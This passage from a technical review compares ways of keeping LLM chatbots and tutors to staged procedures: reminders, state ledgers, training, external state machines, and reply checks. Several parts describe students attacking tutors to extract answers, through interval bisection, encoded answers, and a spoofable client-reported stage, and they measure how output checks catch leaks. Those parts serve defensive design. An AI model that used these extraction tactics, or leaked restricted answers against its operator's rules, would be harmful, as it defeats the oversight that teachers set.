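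The most effective method used a second model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with the behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%. But the second model had an advantage over the fixed reminders, because it worked from the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success.

Unlike a character, a stage also changes during a conversation, so a fixed reminder that repeats all the stages still leaves the model to work out which one applies. To remind the model of the current stage, something has to keep track of it.

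A rule that never changes may not need repeating. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measured how far a chatbot endorses a user's unsupported beliefs. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic prompts to stay grounded, one with a single instruction to adopt a safety-minded persona, and one with neither. On a scale from −1 to 4, where lower is better, conversations with periodic prompts scored 0.55 points lower than those with no intervention.

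Periodic grounding and the single instruction differed by 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18. The interval allows for a small difference, but not one close to the 0.55-point effect. The study had only nine simulated users and relied on LLM judges, so it is weak evidence that a single instruction is enough. It also does not cover conversations longer than 12 turns.

### State written as text

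If a reminder has to contain the current stage, the model itself could write it down. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models to sort the information in a decision problem into facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing an action. When they gave this record back to 12 newer models on the next turn, the share of changed decisions fell from 38.5% to 6.9%. A written record can therefore stabilise behaviour, but the study measured only consistency. A model that had recorded the wrong stage might stick to it just as firmly. One of the researchers has applied for patents on the method.

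*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested whether self-written records are correct. In its scripted conversations of four to eight turns, a user adds, changes and withdraws rules about the form of the answer, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Programs rather than a judge check every reply. A change of stage has a similar structure, because some instructions start to apply and others stop.

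In ordinary chat, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, obeyed 88.7% of the current rules on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth. When it was told to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each answer, every measure got worse. Over whole conversations, obedience to current rules fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, and the share of withdrawn rules that it still followed rose from 10.9% to 16.2%. The share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. Only 0.3% of the lists it wrote were correct. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task and never listed a rule as withdrawn.

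Despite this result, having a model write down its own state can still help. The game shopkeeper described earlier kept to its sequence much better when it wrote down the previous state. Its states followed a known order, while Llama had to maintain an open-ended list, which is harder than naming one of five stages.

The researchers also had code compile the list of current rules and add it to the prompt. The code worked from the script that generated the conversation, so the list contained no errors from misreading the user. On a second set of 300 conversations, which included unfamiliar kinds of rules, the list raised the small model's share of error-free conversations from 29% to 39%. With the list, the model followed current rules more often, but it still followed withdrawn rules about as often as before (14.8% compared with 13.0%). When the list also included the withdrawn rules, under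 a heading with an instruction not to follow them, that rate rose to 38%.

That last figure suggests a risk in prompts that list what the model must not do in the current stage, but the evidence is mixed. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, studied coding requests in which a user withdraws an earlier requirement. With another 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal lowered the share of answers that still met the old requirement from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant note of similar length had no such effect. A note that also stated what to do instead lowered the share to 4.7%. It therefore looks safer to tell a model what to do now as well as what no longer applies.

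Zhu also had code compile the current requirements into a new prompt, and the withdrawn requirement did not reappear in any of 378 usable answers. This was much better than the result from Varshney and Yadav's ledger, probably because Zhu's prompt replaced the conversation and so removed the withdrawn requirement, while the ledger was added to a conversation that still contained it. Replacing the conversation also raised the share of answers that could not be read as code from 0.2% to 6%. It would probably do more harm in counselling, because the counsellor needs to remember what the client has said.

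Stronger models may not need this help. With the small model, the old requirement persisted in 1.1% of answers when the user had set two extra requirements, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, made no such errors in about 600 answers each. The failures of 8-billion-parameter models are therefore a poor guide to how a stronger model will respond to the same prompt. However, the requirement was only to define an extra empty function, so the test does not show how the stronger models would handle a subtle change of stage.

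### Training the rules into the model

Varshney and Yadav then trained the small model to maintain its own record. It first learned from examples to list the current and withdrawn rules and answer accordingly. Next, it generated new conversations and trained on the turns where both the record and the answer were correct. After this, its record was exactly right on 92% of turns in conversations with familiar kinds of rules. Yet it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training.

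The model had learned to track the rules but not to follow its own record of them. Dokme and Heck had found a similar gap in the models they probed, which had the right information but did not always act on it. The training also contained only good answers, and nothing in it discouraged the model from following a withdrawn rule.

The researchers supplied the missing signal in a third round of training, which used 931 pairs of answers and took 17 minutes. Most pairs contained one answer that followed a withdrawn rule and one correct answer, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the correct one. The table shows the results on the 300 conversations that included unfamiliar rules.

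| Condition | Current rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed | Error-free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Untrained model with code-compiled ledger | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |
| After two rounds of training | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After all three rounds | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |

The fully trained model roughly matched the perfect ledger on error-free conversations without outside help. To check that the content of the pairs mattered, the researchers swapped the labels in half of them, and the benefit disappeared. Training also clearly improved a Qwen model's handling of withdrawn rules, but in a repeat of the Llama training, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

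Training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a general test of following instructions in a single message, from 72.5% to 66.0%. In conversations with unfamiliar rules, the model's records were exactly right on only half of the turns, so a designer could not rely on them to show which rules the model was applying.

Another approach is to train a model on a single procedure. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three flowcharts as the comparison with LangGraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of conversations that followed paths through each flowchart, and the researchers trained small models on these conversations. The trained model then receives only a short prompt, such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant", which contains no stages or rules.

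On Zoom support and insurance, a trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 87% to 98% of the scores of Claude with the whole flowchart in its prompt. The failure rates differed more. The trained model failed in 11% of Zoom conversations and 9% of insurance conversations, compared with 0.5% and 5% for Claude with the full prompt. Compared with Claude under LangGraph, the trained model failed about as often on Zoom support and about half as often on insurance.

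For travel booking, the researchers compared a trained 3-billion-parameter model with an untrained version of the same model under an external orchestrator. The trained model received higher average ratings but failed slightly more often, in 11 of 200 conversations compared with 9. The comparison also favours training, because the trained model had learned from 1,912 conversations written by a much stronger model. It does not show how a trained model would perform under an orchestrator.

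The main benefit of training is lower cost. Dennis and colleagues estimate that a conversation with the trained model costs between 1/128 and 1/462 as much as one with Claude and the full prompt. But the procedure becomes harder to inspect and change. A designer can correct a rule in a prompt or a transition table immediately, whereas changing the trained procedure requires generating new conversations and retraining the model, and the retraining cycle takes 30 to 50 minutes. As in a prompt-only design, the designer also has no stored stage to check when a conversation goes wrong.

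## How an external state machine runs one turn

An external state machine uses the stored stage at several points between the user's message and the reply. Ilagan and Ilagan set out the process as a loop, in which a program called the controller decides what may happen and the language model words the reply. They propose a design and measure no outcomes, so the loop shows how to build such a system, not how well it works. In simplified form, one turn runs like this:

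```
intent      = classify(message, state)
inputs      = extract(message, state)
result      = validate(inputs, state)
actions     = permitted_actions(intent, result, state)
disclosures = permitted_disclosures(state)
context     = build_context(state, result, actions, disclosures)
reply       = model(context)
if not check(reply, actions, disclosures):
    reply   = recovery(state, result, actions)
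state       = commit(state, message, result, reply)
```

Here `classify` sorts the message by type, for example a question, a revision, a request for restricted material or a proposal to move on. `extract` picks out content the rules need, such as a draft problem statement, and `validate` tests it against the exit condition and lists what is missing. The controller decides what the system may do and reveal in this turn. It puts these limits into the context, which is the text the model receives, and the model writes a reply. If the reply breaks them, the controller replaces it with a recovery reply that steers the user back to the current task. The stored state changes only in the last line, so the model cannot change the stage just by writing as if it had changed.

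`classify` and `extract` usually need a model, which can misread the message. For the check, Ilagan and Ilagan suggest keyword filters, pattern matching or a second classifier, each of which can miss a violation. The loop therefore guarantees that the stage changes only according to the rules, but not that every reply suits the stage.

### A tutor at turn 3

A tutor, for example, might have three stages. In Attempt, the tutor asks for the student's first step and gives no help with the method. In Hint, it may name an operation but not carry it out. In Solution, it may show the full working. The conversation moves from Attempt to Hint once the student has written a step, right or wrong, and from Hint to Solution once the student has tried again after a hint.

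The problem is 3x + 7 = 22. At turn 3, the student has not written any working and asks, "Can you just tell me what x is?" The stored state at that moment is:

```
stage:          Attempt
problem:        3x + 7 = 22
student_steps:  none
hints_given:    0
```

The controller sends the model the student's message and this text:

> The student is solving 3x + 7 = 22, has not written a step yet and has just asked for the answer. Reply in one or two sentences. You may ask for a first step or explain what the question means. Do not name an operation, carry out a calculation or give the value of x.

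The whole turn could then go as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Classify | Request for restricted material |
| Extract | No working in the message |
| Validate | Exit condition not met: no step from the student |
| Permitted actions | Ask for a first step; explain the question |
| Permitted disclosures | The problem as set |
| Build context | The text above |
| Generate | "You're nearly there! Take 7 from both sides to get 15. So what is x?" |
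| Check | Fails: the draft names an operation and contains 15, which is not in the problem |
| Recover | "Let's start with one step. What would you try first to get x on its own?" |
| Commit | Stage stays at Attempt; a step from the student is still pending |

In this example, the stored stage was correct and the model received the right instructions for it, but the model still wrote a hint. Only the check kept the hint from reaching the student.

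The order of the steps also affects how soon the student sees a stage change. Suppose the student writes "3x = 15" at turn 4, which meets the exit condition for Attempt. Ilagan and Ilagan's controller works out the permitted disclosures from the old stage and commits the new one only after the reply, so the student would get another request for a first step and have to wait until turn 5 for a hint. A designer can avoid the delay by changing the stage before building the context.

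The designer must also choose how much of the conversation to include in the context. The published loop does not list the transcript among the context's inputs. Without it, the tutor would have only the earlier remarks that the controller had stored. The conversational systems described below all send the model the earlier conversation.

### The same turn in a prompt-only design

In a prompt-only design, the tutor's prompt could read:

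> You are a maths tutor. Start in the Attempt stage, where you ask for the student's first step and give no help with the method. Once the student has written a step, move to Hint, where you may name an operation but not carry it out. Once the student has tried again after a hint, move to Solution and show the full working. Never skip a stage. The problem is 3x + 7 = 22.

The model now has to detect that the student has not written a step, infer that the stage is still Attempt and write a reply that stays within that stage's limits. It may well do so, and the student may get the same question as in the table. But if it writes the draft about taking 7 from both sides, the draft goes straight to the student and stays in the transcript, where it looks like a hint. At turn 4, the model could then mistake the student's first step for a second attempt and show the full solution.

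LLMs tend to give away more of a solution than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), LLMs helping with problems revealed the full solution in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for human helpers. Another 45.1% of the LLMs' help stopped just short of the solution, compared with 29.7% of the humans'. People sometimes only confirmed that the work so far was right or only ruled out a wrong approach, which the LLMs never did.

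### What triggers a change of stage

A state machine needs some signal that a stage is over. StateFlow, an early state machine for LLMs by Wu and colleagues, got most of these signals by matching text. Its machine for database questions has the states Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. If the database returns an error message, the machine moves to Error. It moves to Solve after a successful command that describes a table, and to Verify after a successful query. In Verify, the model judges its own result. A counter stops the process if it keeps cycling between states. With GPT-3.5, the machine cost about a fifth as much to run as a single prompt with worked examples, mainly because no state needed more than 400 tokens of instructions, while the single prompt had 2,043.

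Text matching works here because a database command either succeeds or returns an error. It is harder to tell whether a student's message, such as "Do you take the 7 away or something?", counts as a step, so systems that talk to people often use a model to decide.

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos et al., 2026), the model that holds the conversation also decides when a step is finished. The chatbot takes users through steps such as choosing a goal, making it specific and planning an action. To make the goal specific, the prompt requires a definite time and a measurable outcome, and instructs the model to ask about whatever is missing. Once the model judges the goal specific enough, it calls `got_specific_goal` with the final wording. The program verifies the call and moves to the next step.

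All participants reached the last step, in conversations of more than 30 turns, and the researchers considered the mechanism reliable. But a model that always advanced too early would also reach the end, so the quality of the goals is better evidence. In a randomised experiment with 543 people, users' goals averaged 2.74 out of 4 for specificity in a version of the chatbot that moved on after any reply, and 3.41 in a version where the model asked for missing details before it called the function. That gain combines the effects of the follow-up questions and the transition rule, and none of the five versions used a single prompt for the whole procedure.

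A correctly formatted function call can still have the wrong content. `got_specific_goal` takes one piece of text, which may not include a date. Where the subject allows it, a designer can add code to check the content. In the tutor example, the code could test whether the text contains an equation. The method also depends on the model. When Schimpf and colleagues ran their study in December 2024, they found only one version of GPT-4o reliable enough to manage the transitions. They also kept its output less varied than usual because it otherwise sometimes strayed from the intended behaviour.

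*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses a separate model call to judge the conversation's progress. The conversation has four phases: telling the story, exploring a painful belief, considering alternatives and closing. At each turn, one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply, using only the current phase's instructions. A parallel call checks the last three exchanges against five milestones, such as whether the user has voiced a core negative belief and whether the conversation has challenged it. The researchers separated the two jobs partly because a model that has to both comfort users and challenge their beliefs tends to comfort them without challenging them.

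The phases advance mainly by turn count, with a limit of 18 turns for the whole session. The conversation cannot leave the second phase until the judge has found a core belief, but no other transition requires a milestone. The judge and the reply are separate calls that run at the same time, so the judge's verdict can affect the next reply but not the current one.

In a trial with 254 adults, average distress fell by 9.2 points after a week among chatbot users and by 3.7 points among people who only filled in questionnaires. This result supports the chatbot as a whole but does not show what the judge or the phases contributed.

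A timer can also trigger the change of stage, as in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*. Participants in that study explained intellectual humility in their own words in the first stage, applied it to given scenarios in the second, and made up their own examples in the third.

A timer changes stages regardless of what the student writes, which avoids errors from misread messages but prevents the system from adapting to the student's progress. With a four-minute timer, a student who wrote "3x = 15" after thirty seconds would have to wait for a hint, and a student who wrote nothing would still get one at four minutes. The study does not show whether timed stages helped, because the control group's conversations used the same kind of staged prompting on unrelated topics.

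The server in that study also relied on the participant's device to report the stage. This does little harm in an experiment, but a student could exploit it to get the solution. Kadir's tutor releases a worked answer only if a trusted record, for example from the teacher, authorises it for that problem. In tests, the program accepted all 20 valid authorisations. It rejected all 20 requests in which the user merely claimed permission, and all 20 in which the record did not match.

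### Withholding later material

Once the program knows the stage, it can keep material for later stages out of the prompt. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* describes a simulator that does this, Evoke-Sim. It plays smokers so that developers can test chatbots for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Each of its 83 profiles, based on conversations with real smokers, lists a client's background, motivations for quitting, barriers and possible next steps.

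At the start, the prompt contains only the client's background, without any items that the researchers deleted because they repeated hidden information. After each message from the counsellor, code decides whether to add one item of hidden information to the prompt, add nothing or have the client refuse. It adds an item only if the counsellor has asked about that kind of information, and adds nothing if the counsellor asks about three or more kinds at once. If the counsellor argues or lectures, the client refuses to answer or defends smoking. Possible next steps stay hidden until the third stage, which begins when the client's statements in favour of change outnumber those against it by at least three over the last ten turns.

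The researchers compared Evoke-Sim with clients whose prompt contained the full profile from the start. With competent counsellors, the full-profile clients revealed up to 20% of the other items in the first few turns, while Evoke-Sim clients generally revealed them more slowly. A deliberately confrontational counsellor got 89% of the full-profile clients to commit to a change, but none of the Evoke-Sim clients. Evoke-Sim clients can also refuse or end the conversation early, so withholding alone does not explain this difference.

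Hiding information did not stop the model from making things up. With the same counsellor, Evoke-Sim clients invented facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 55% for full-profile clients and 7% for real people. These rates are not fully comparable. A hidden item that an Evoke-Sim client guessed correctly would still count as invented, and the real clients' rate is low partly because the researchers extracted the profiles from those clients' own conversations. Even so, the simulated clients often made up facts to fill gaps in what they knew.

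In a maths lesson, leaving the answer x = 5 out of the prompt achieves little when the model can solve the equation itself. Ilagan and Ilagan claim that withholding information ensures that the model cannot disclose unauthorised information, but their own example does not support this. Their controller withholds templates for interview questions, but an LLM can write such questions without a template.

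Withholding is more useful for facts that exist only in the designer's records, such as a fictional client's history or the lowest price a seller will accept. But a fact stays in the transcript once the system reveals it, so returning to an earlier stage does not hide it again.

### Instructing the model and checking the reply

When the model already knows the restricted material, the prompt can tell it what to hold back. For example, Schimpf and colleagues told one version of their chatbot not to give any examples or suggestions. Despite such instructions, the model may reveal what it should withhold, or withhold what it is allowed to give. In one of Kadir's tests, the tutor was authorised to give the answer in response to 20 requests, but only 14 of its drafts gave it directly. The program replaced the other six with a prepared text that contained the answer.

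A check can catch a failed instruction only if its rule covers the violation. In the tutor example, a filter for the numbers 5 and 15 catches the draft at turn 3. It would miss "What is 22 minus 7, shared between three?", which gives away the whole method without using either number. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors, defines a leak more broadly and counts "20 + 4" as giving away the answer 24. It does not count repeating what the student has already written, so the tutor may mention 15 once the student has written "3x = 15".

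Kadir measured how such checks affect leaks and helpfulness. The code check searches each draft for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and decisive operations, and replaces a failed draft with prepared text. An optional second check uses a model to compare the conversation with the reference solution. Three LLM judges then checked the 599 replies for leaks and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 2.

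| Design | Replies replaced | Leaks according to most judges | Leaks according to any judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no check | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, code check | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.5, code and model checks | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict check | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Prepared guiding text only | – | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no check | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |

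The strict check removed every leak that most judges had found, but it replaced 97% of the drafts. Students would then be reading mostly prepared text, and a tutor that used only prepared text scored better on both leaks and helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a tutoring prompt that contained no reference solution, leaked far less than Gemini 3.5 and was much more helpful than any of the checked versions. Kadir did not design this as a controlled comparison, so it does not show whether the model or the prompt made the difference. The result still suggests trying a better prompt or another model before adding a check that rejects most replies.

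More leaks got through than the zeros in the table suggest. In another of Kadir's experiments, three people rated a sample of replies, and the LLM judges found only about a tenth of the leaks that at least two of them saw. The checks still helped, since the human raters found leaks in 16 of 119 replies with checks and 32 of 117 without them.

Rules that code can apply are also easy to overfit to known cases. On a set of 200 test replies, Kadir's first code check caught 40% of the leaks. After a revision based on those replies, it caught all the leaks in the set. On 200 new replies, which disguised the answer in various encodings, the revised check caught none. The model-based check caught 83% of those leaks, although it had added nothing on the ordinary drafts. A second model may therefore be worth adding mainly when students try to trick the tutor.

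Kadir then tested both checks together on 480 simulated conversations in which students tried to extract the answer. The number that most judges marked as leaking it fell from 42 to 8. Seven of the eight had leaked before the checks, and the replacement text caused the leak in the other. The most persistent attack was interval bisection, in which a student narrows down the range that contains the answer. With the equation above, the student could ask whether x is more than 4 and then whether it is less than 6. The two replies together give the answer if x is a whole number, though neither does alone. Four of the 40 conversations with this attack still leaked, even though the model-based check reads the whole conversation.

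## Reading the user's message into state

A check on the reply comes at the end of a turn, when the program may already be working from the wrong stage. The transition rules are only as reliable as the state reader that supplies their inputs. If a rule moves the conversation to Close when `meeting_confirmed` is true, the state reader has to determine whether a customer who says "Thursday could work, I suppose" has confirmed a meeting.

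Designs that block actions outright also depend on this step. The system in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) matches each turn to a graph of tasks before its gate acts, so an unexpectedly worded request could change what the gate does.

### How readers go wrong

*Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of error: missing a field that the user mentioned, inventing a field that the user never mentioned, and filling in the right field with the wrong value. The researchers trained three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to read the MultiWOZ service dialogues, which have 30 fields. The Llama model missed at least one field on 23.7% of turns and invented at least one on 12.2%. The other two models also missed fields more often than they invented them, and wrong values were a minor problem for all three.

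When the reader misses a field, the conversation tends to stall because the stage's exit condition never becomes true. An invented field can make the conversation advance too early. A wrong value can send it down the wrong branch, for example when the reader records a hesitation as a refusal.

Small error rates add up over fields as they do over turns. The Llama model had an F1 score of 95.2 out of 100 on individual fields, but it got the whole state right on only 64.3% of turns. If errors are independent and each field is 99% accurate, a state with five fields is fully correct 95% of the time and one with 30 fields only 74%. An error in a field that no rule uses does not affect the stage, so these figures overstate the risk of a wrong transition.

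*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested an older version of ChatGPT on sequences of instructions and found that two kinds of error became much more common as the number of steps grew. These were the "dirty read", in which the model carries an earlier error forward, and the "hallucinated update", in which it changes a correct value although nothing has happened to it.

A reader can also miss a change. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested the effect of an outdated record on seven models, using five scenarios in which a user changed or withdrew a rule. In one scenario, the user asked for every answer to end with the word END, then changed the word to DONE. Given only the transcript, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 answers. When the researchers added a record that still listed the old rule as active, the models followed it in 26 of 35 answers, compared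 with none when the record was up to date.

An outdated record was thus much worse than no record, because the models followed it over what the user had just said. Zhu and Yuan supplied the outdated record on purpose, so the test shows how much harm a missed update can do, not how often readers miss one. Besides filling in blanks, a reader therefore has to replace values that the user revises and, after task switches like those Tack and colleagues tested, work out which old values still apply.

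### Four designs on scripted sales calls

*Towards Reliable Instruction-Following in LLM Multi-Turn Workflows* (Wanjiku, Zhurba and Yifat, 2026), a whitepaper from the company AAI Labs, compares a prompt-only design with an external state machine that uses a model to read the user's messages. AAI Labs shares the prompts and transcripts only on request. In the test, an LLM agent tried to book a sales meeting with a business customer. It was supposed to introduce itself, check that it was speaking to the decision-maker, ask one or two questions about the customer's needs (the discovery stage), make its pitch and then agree a time. Two further stages dealt with objections and with customers the product did not suit.

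The first design was a single prompt. The second kept that prompt and added an observer, a model that followed the conversation in parallel and inserted corrections. In the third, a model read each exchange and chose the next stage, and the program added that stage's instructions to the agent's prompt. In the external state machine, a model filled in a longer list of fields, such as `meeting_confirmed` and `meeting_ended_by_user`. Code then chose the stage from those fields and replaced the agent's whole prompt with the one for that stage.

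The researchers played the customers, following scripts. The customer cooperated in half of the calls and raised objections in the other half. They tested each design with three models and with prompts of roughly 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 characters. The longer prompts contained the same rules plus example dialogues, answers to objections and information about the company. They ran six calls for each combination, for a total of 216 calls averaging eight turns.

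A judge model, GPT-5.2, gave each call an adherence score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent went through the stages in order without skipping any. It also counted step violations, which are steps that the agent skipped, took out of order or reached too early. The table shows the averages for GPT-5.1.

| Design | Adherence, 5K | Adherence, 10K | Adherence, 20K | Violations, 5K | Violations, 10K | Violations, 20K |
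|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Single prompt with observer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Model chooses stage | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| External state machine | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

The single prompt improved as it grew longer, and at the longest length it had a higher adherence score than the state machine. But the state machine had fewer violations at every length. At the shortest, it had 6 violations in six calls, versus 19 for the single prompt. It also never repeated a question the customer had already answered, while the single-prompt agent repeated such questions 1.17 times per call. The design in which a model chose the stage had the highest adherence at every length.

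Each figure is an average of six calls, so one call scoring 0 instead of 1 lowers it by 0.17. The rise and fall in the state machine's adherence (0.77, 0.86, 0.78) may therefore be chance. Wanjiku and colleagues suggest that a long fixed prompt competes with the stage instructions for the model's attention, which is plausible, but there is too little data to establish it. The difference in violations at the shortest length is large enough to take more seriously.

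The judge may also be unreliable. With the longest prompt, the single-prompt calls got better adherence scores than the state-machine calls, despite having more violations counted by the judge. The whitepaper attributes most of the remaining violations in the last two designs, about one per call, to mistakes by the judge. If the judge made similar mistakes in the other two designs, their counts are too high as well.

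The biggest weakness is that the researchers tested the single prompt and the observer in spoken calls and the other two designs in a text window. Speech brings transcription errors and interruptions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the channel. The most persistent violation was a skipped or incomplete introduction, which occurred in 14 of the 18 single-prompt calls with GPT-5.1. A customer can interrupt a spoken introduction but not a typed one, so the channel might account for some of these violations. The whitepaper's proposed remedy is a fixed instruction at the start of the call, which does not require a state machine.

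### What the other two models add

The averages over all prompt lengths show how much the benefit depended on the model.

| Design | GPT-5.1 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Single prompt with observer | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Model chooses stage | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| External state machine | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The single prompt scored higher on average than the observer with every model, yet Wanjiku and colleagues rank the observer above it and conclude that their ranking of the four designs holds for all three models. On this measure, the state machine mainly helped Llama, which was the worst at following the single prompt and gained 0.22. GPT-5.1 and Qwen gained only 0.01 each, so the paper's other conclusion, that the design matters more than the model, holds only for Llama.

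The GPT-5.1 results may also understate what a state machine can do, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini read the user's messages in those calls, while Llama and Qwen each acted as both agent and reader. The state machine scored slightly higher with Llama in both roles (0.82) than with GPT-5.1 and its smaller reader (0.80). The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but it suggests that a better agent cannot make up for a weak reader.

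### Stalled states and missed goodbyes

Most of the state machine failures that the whitepaper describes came from missed fields. Customers explicitly agreed to a meeting, but the reader did not update `meeting_confirmed`, so the agent kept pitching. When customers said goodbye, the reader often failed to update `meeting_ended_by_user`, so the agent kept talking. In other calls, the reader did not detect that the decision-maker was already on the line, so the agent kept asking to be put through.

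In each case, the code applied its rule correctly to a wrong value. The agent could see the customer's agreement in the transcript, but its prompt still told it to pitch. An agent with a single prompt might have responded to the agreement directly. Wanjiku and colleagues consider such failures more disruptive than the single-prompt agent's, which resembled an overeager salesperson's mistakes.

The whitepaper attributes the missed fields to the growing length of the conversation. Length can explain only some of the misses, because the calls were short and the reader also missed the decision-maker at the beginning. The whitepaper gives no counts for these failures, so it is unclear how much of the state machine's lost adherence was due to them.

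By contrast, the design in which a model chose the stage sometimes mistook mild resistance for a final refusal and jumped to the end of the call, skipping the stage for handling objections. With Llama and Qwen, it sometimes moved to the pitch before the agent had asked about the customer's needs.

Reading also takes time. With GPT-5.1, the state machine needed 4.5 to 5.1 seconds per turn, depending on prompt length, and the design in which a model chose the stage needed 2.9 to 3.2 seconds. Both made an extra model call, but the state machine's reader had to generate far more fields. Wanjiku and colleagues consider the state machine too slow for live calls. They give no latency for the single prompt, so we can't tell from these figures how much delay either design added.

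The observer avoided the wait by running in the background, but its corrections sometimes came a turn late, like the parallel judge's verdicts in the breakup chatbot. With Llama, which the researchers accessed through a slower routing service, late corrections confused the agent, and adherence fell below that of the single prompt.

### A robot assistant with six small models

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which both designs received the same scripted messages. The assistant helps an operator teach a robot arm to move objects by demonstrating the task. The operator starts a series, prepares the area from which the robot picks up objects, records one or more demonstrations and ends the series. At each turn, the assistant must choose one of six actions, such as `start_demonstration`,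 `end_demonstration` or `no_action`, and write a reply.

In the prompt-only design, one model call did both jobs, using a prompt that explained the order of the actions and what each one required. In the state-machine design, the first call identified the action the operator wanted. Code then checked whether the current state allowed that action and updated the state, and a second call wrote the reply based on the result. If an operator tried to end a series during a demonstration, for example, the code would reject the action and the second call would explain why.

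The researchers tested six models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They ran the two Qwen models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, making eight configurations in total. Each went through 166 turns in five scenarios, and a human reviewer judged whether the assistant had chosen the right action. The table shows the share of correct actions for three configurations, with the prompt-only result first and the state-machine result second.

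| Scenario | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B, thinking | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sequence | 0.579 → 0.947 | 0.842 → 0.947 | 0.789 → 0.947 |
| Uncertain operator | 0.812 → 0.938 | 0.938 → 0.812 | 0.875 → 0.938 |
| Invalid or misordered actions | 0.571 → 0.893 | 0.857 → 0.893 | 0.929 → 0.929 |
| Repeated iterations | 0.655 → 0.966 | 0.897 → 0.966 | 0.931 → 0.828 |
| Vague replies and manipulation | 0.511 → 0.889 | 0.933 → 0.889 | 0.756 → 0.867 |

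Across eight configurations and five scenarios, the state machine did better in 29 of 40 comparisons, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. Averaged over the scenarios, every configuration improved, but LLaMA 3.1 8B gained 0.30 and Qwen3 14B in thinking mode only 0.01. As with the sales calls, a model that did badly with the prompt alone had the most to gain.

Some of the differences are based on very few turns. Judging by the scores, the scenario with the uncertain operator had only 16 turns, so Qwen's fall from 0.938 to 0.812 means two more mistakes. In the scenario with repeated iterations, which had 58 turns, LLaMA 3.1 8B went from 38 correct actions to 56, and GPT-OSS 20B went from 54 to 48.

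Garcia and colleagues do not explain the loss for GPT-OSS, but the design makes such losses possible. The code can reject an action that the current state forbids, but it cannot detect a wrong action that the state allows. Nor can it supply the right action if the reader picks `no_action` when the operator wanted to start. Even with the state machine and repeated iterations, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the smallest model, chose the right action in only 21% of turns, compared with 17% with the prompt alone. Yet the reviewer judged about 90% of its replies relevant in both designs. A reply can fit the chosen action well even when that action is wrong, so a fluent conversation is weak evidence that the stored state is correct.

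The test does not isolate the effect of storing the state. The state-machine design also split the work between two model calls, and choosing an action may be easier when the model does not have to write the reply too. The prompt-only assistant also discarded its oldest messages when the conversation exceeded a limit. If any conversation with repeated iterations reached that limit, the assistant lost part of its only record of what had happened.

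The task also makes the user's messages relatively easy to interpret. An operator who says "start the demonstration" nearly names the action, while a counselling client rarely says anything that matches an exit condition so directly. Even so, every model in both designs made errors on the operator's vaguer remarks, such as "I'm done".

The extra call added 2.5 to 6.3 seconds per turn for six of the eight configurations, 39 seconds for Qwen3 14B in thinking mode, and 45 seconds for GPT-OSS 20B. These tests ran on a workstation with a modest graphics processor, and faster hardware would reduce the delays. The state machine can also let a designer use a smaller model. LLaMA 3.1 8B with the state machine chose the right action more often on average (0.93) than Qwen3 14B in thinking mode with the prompt alone (0.89), and it was much faster.

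### Giving the reader less to fill in

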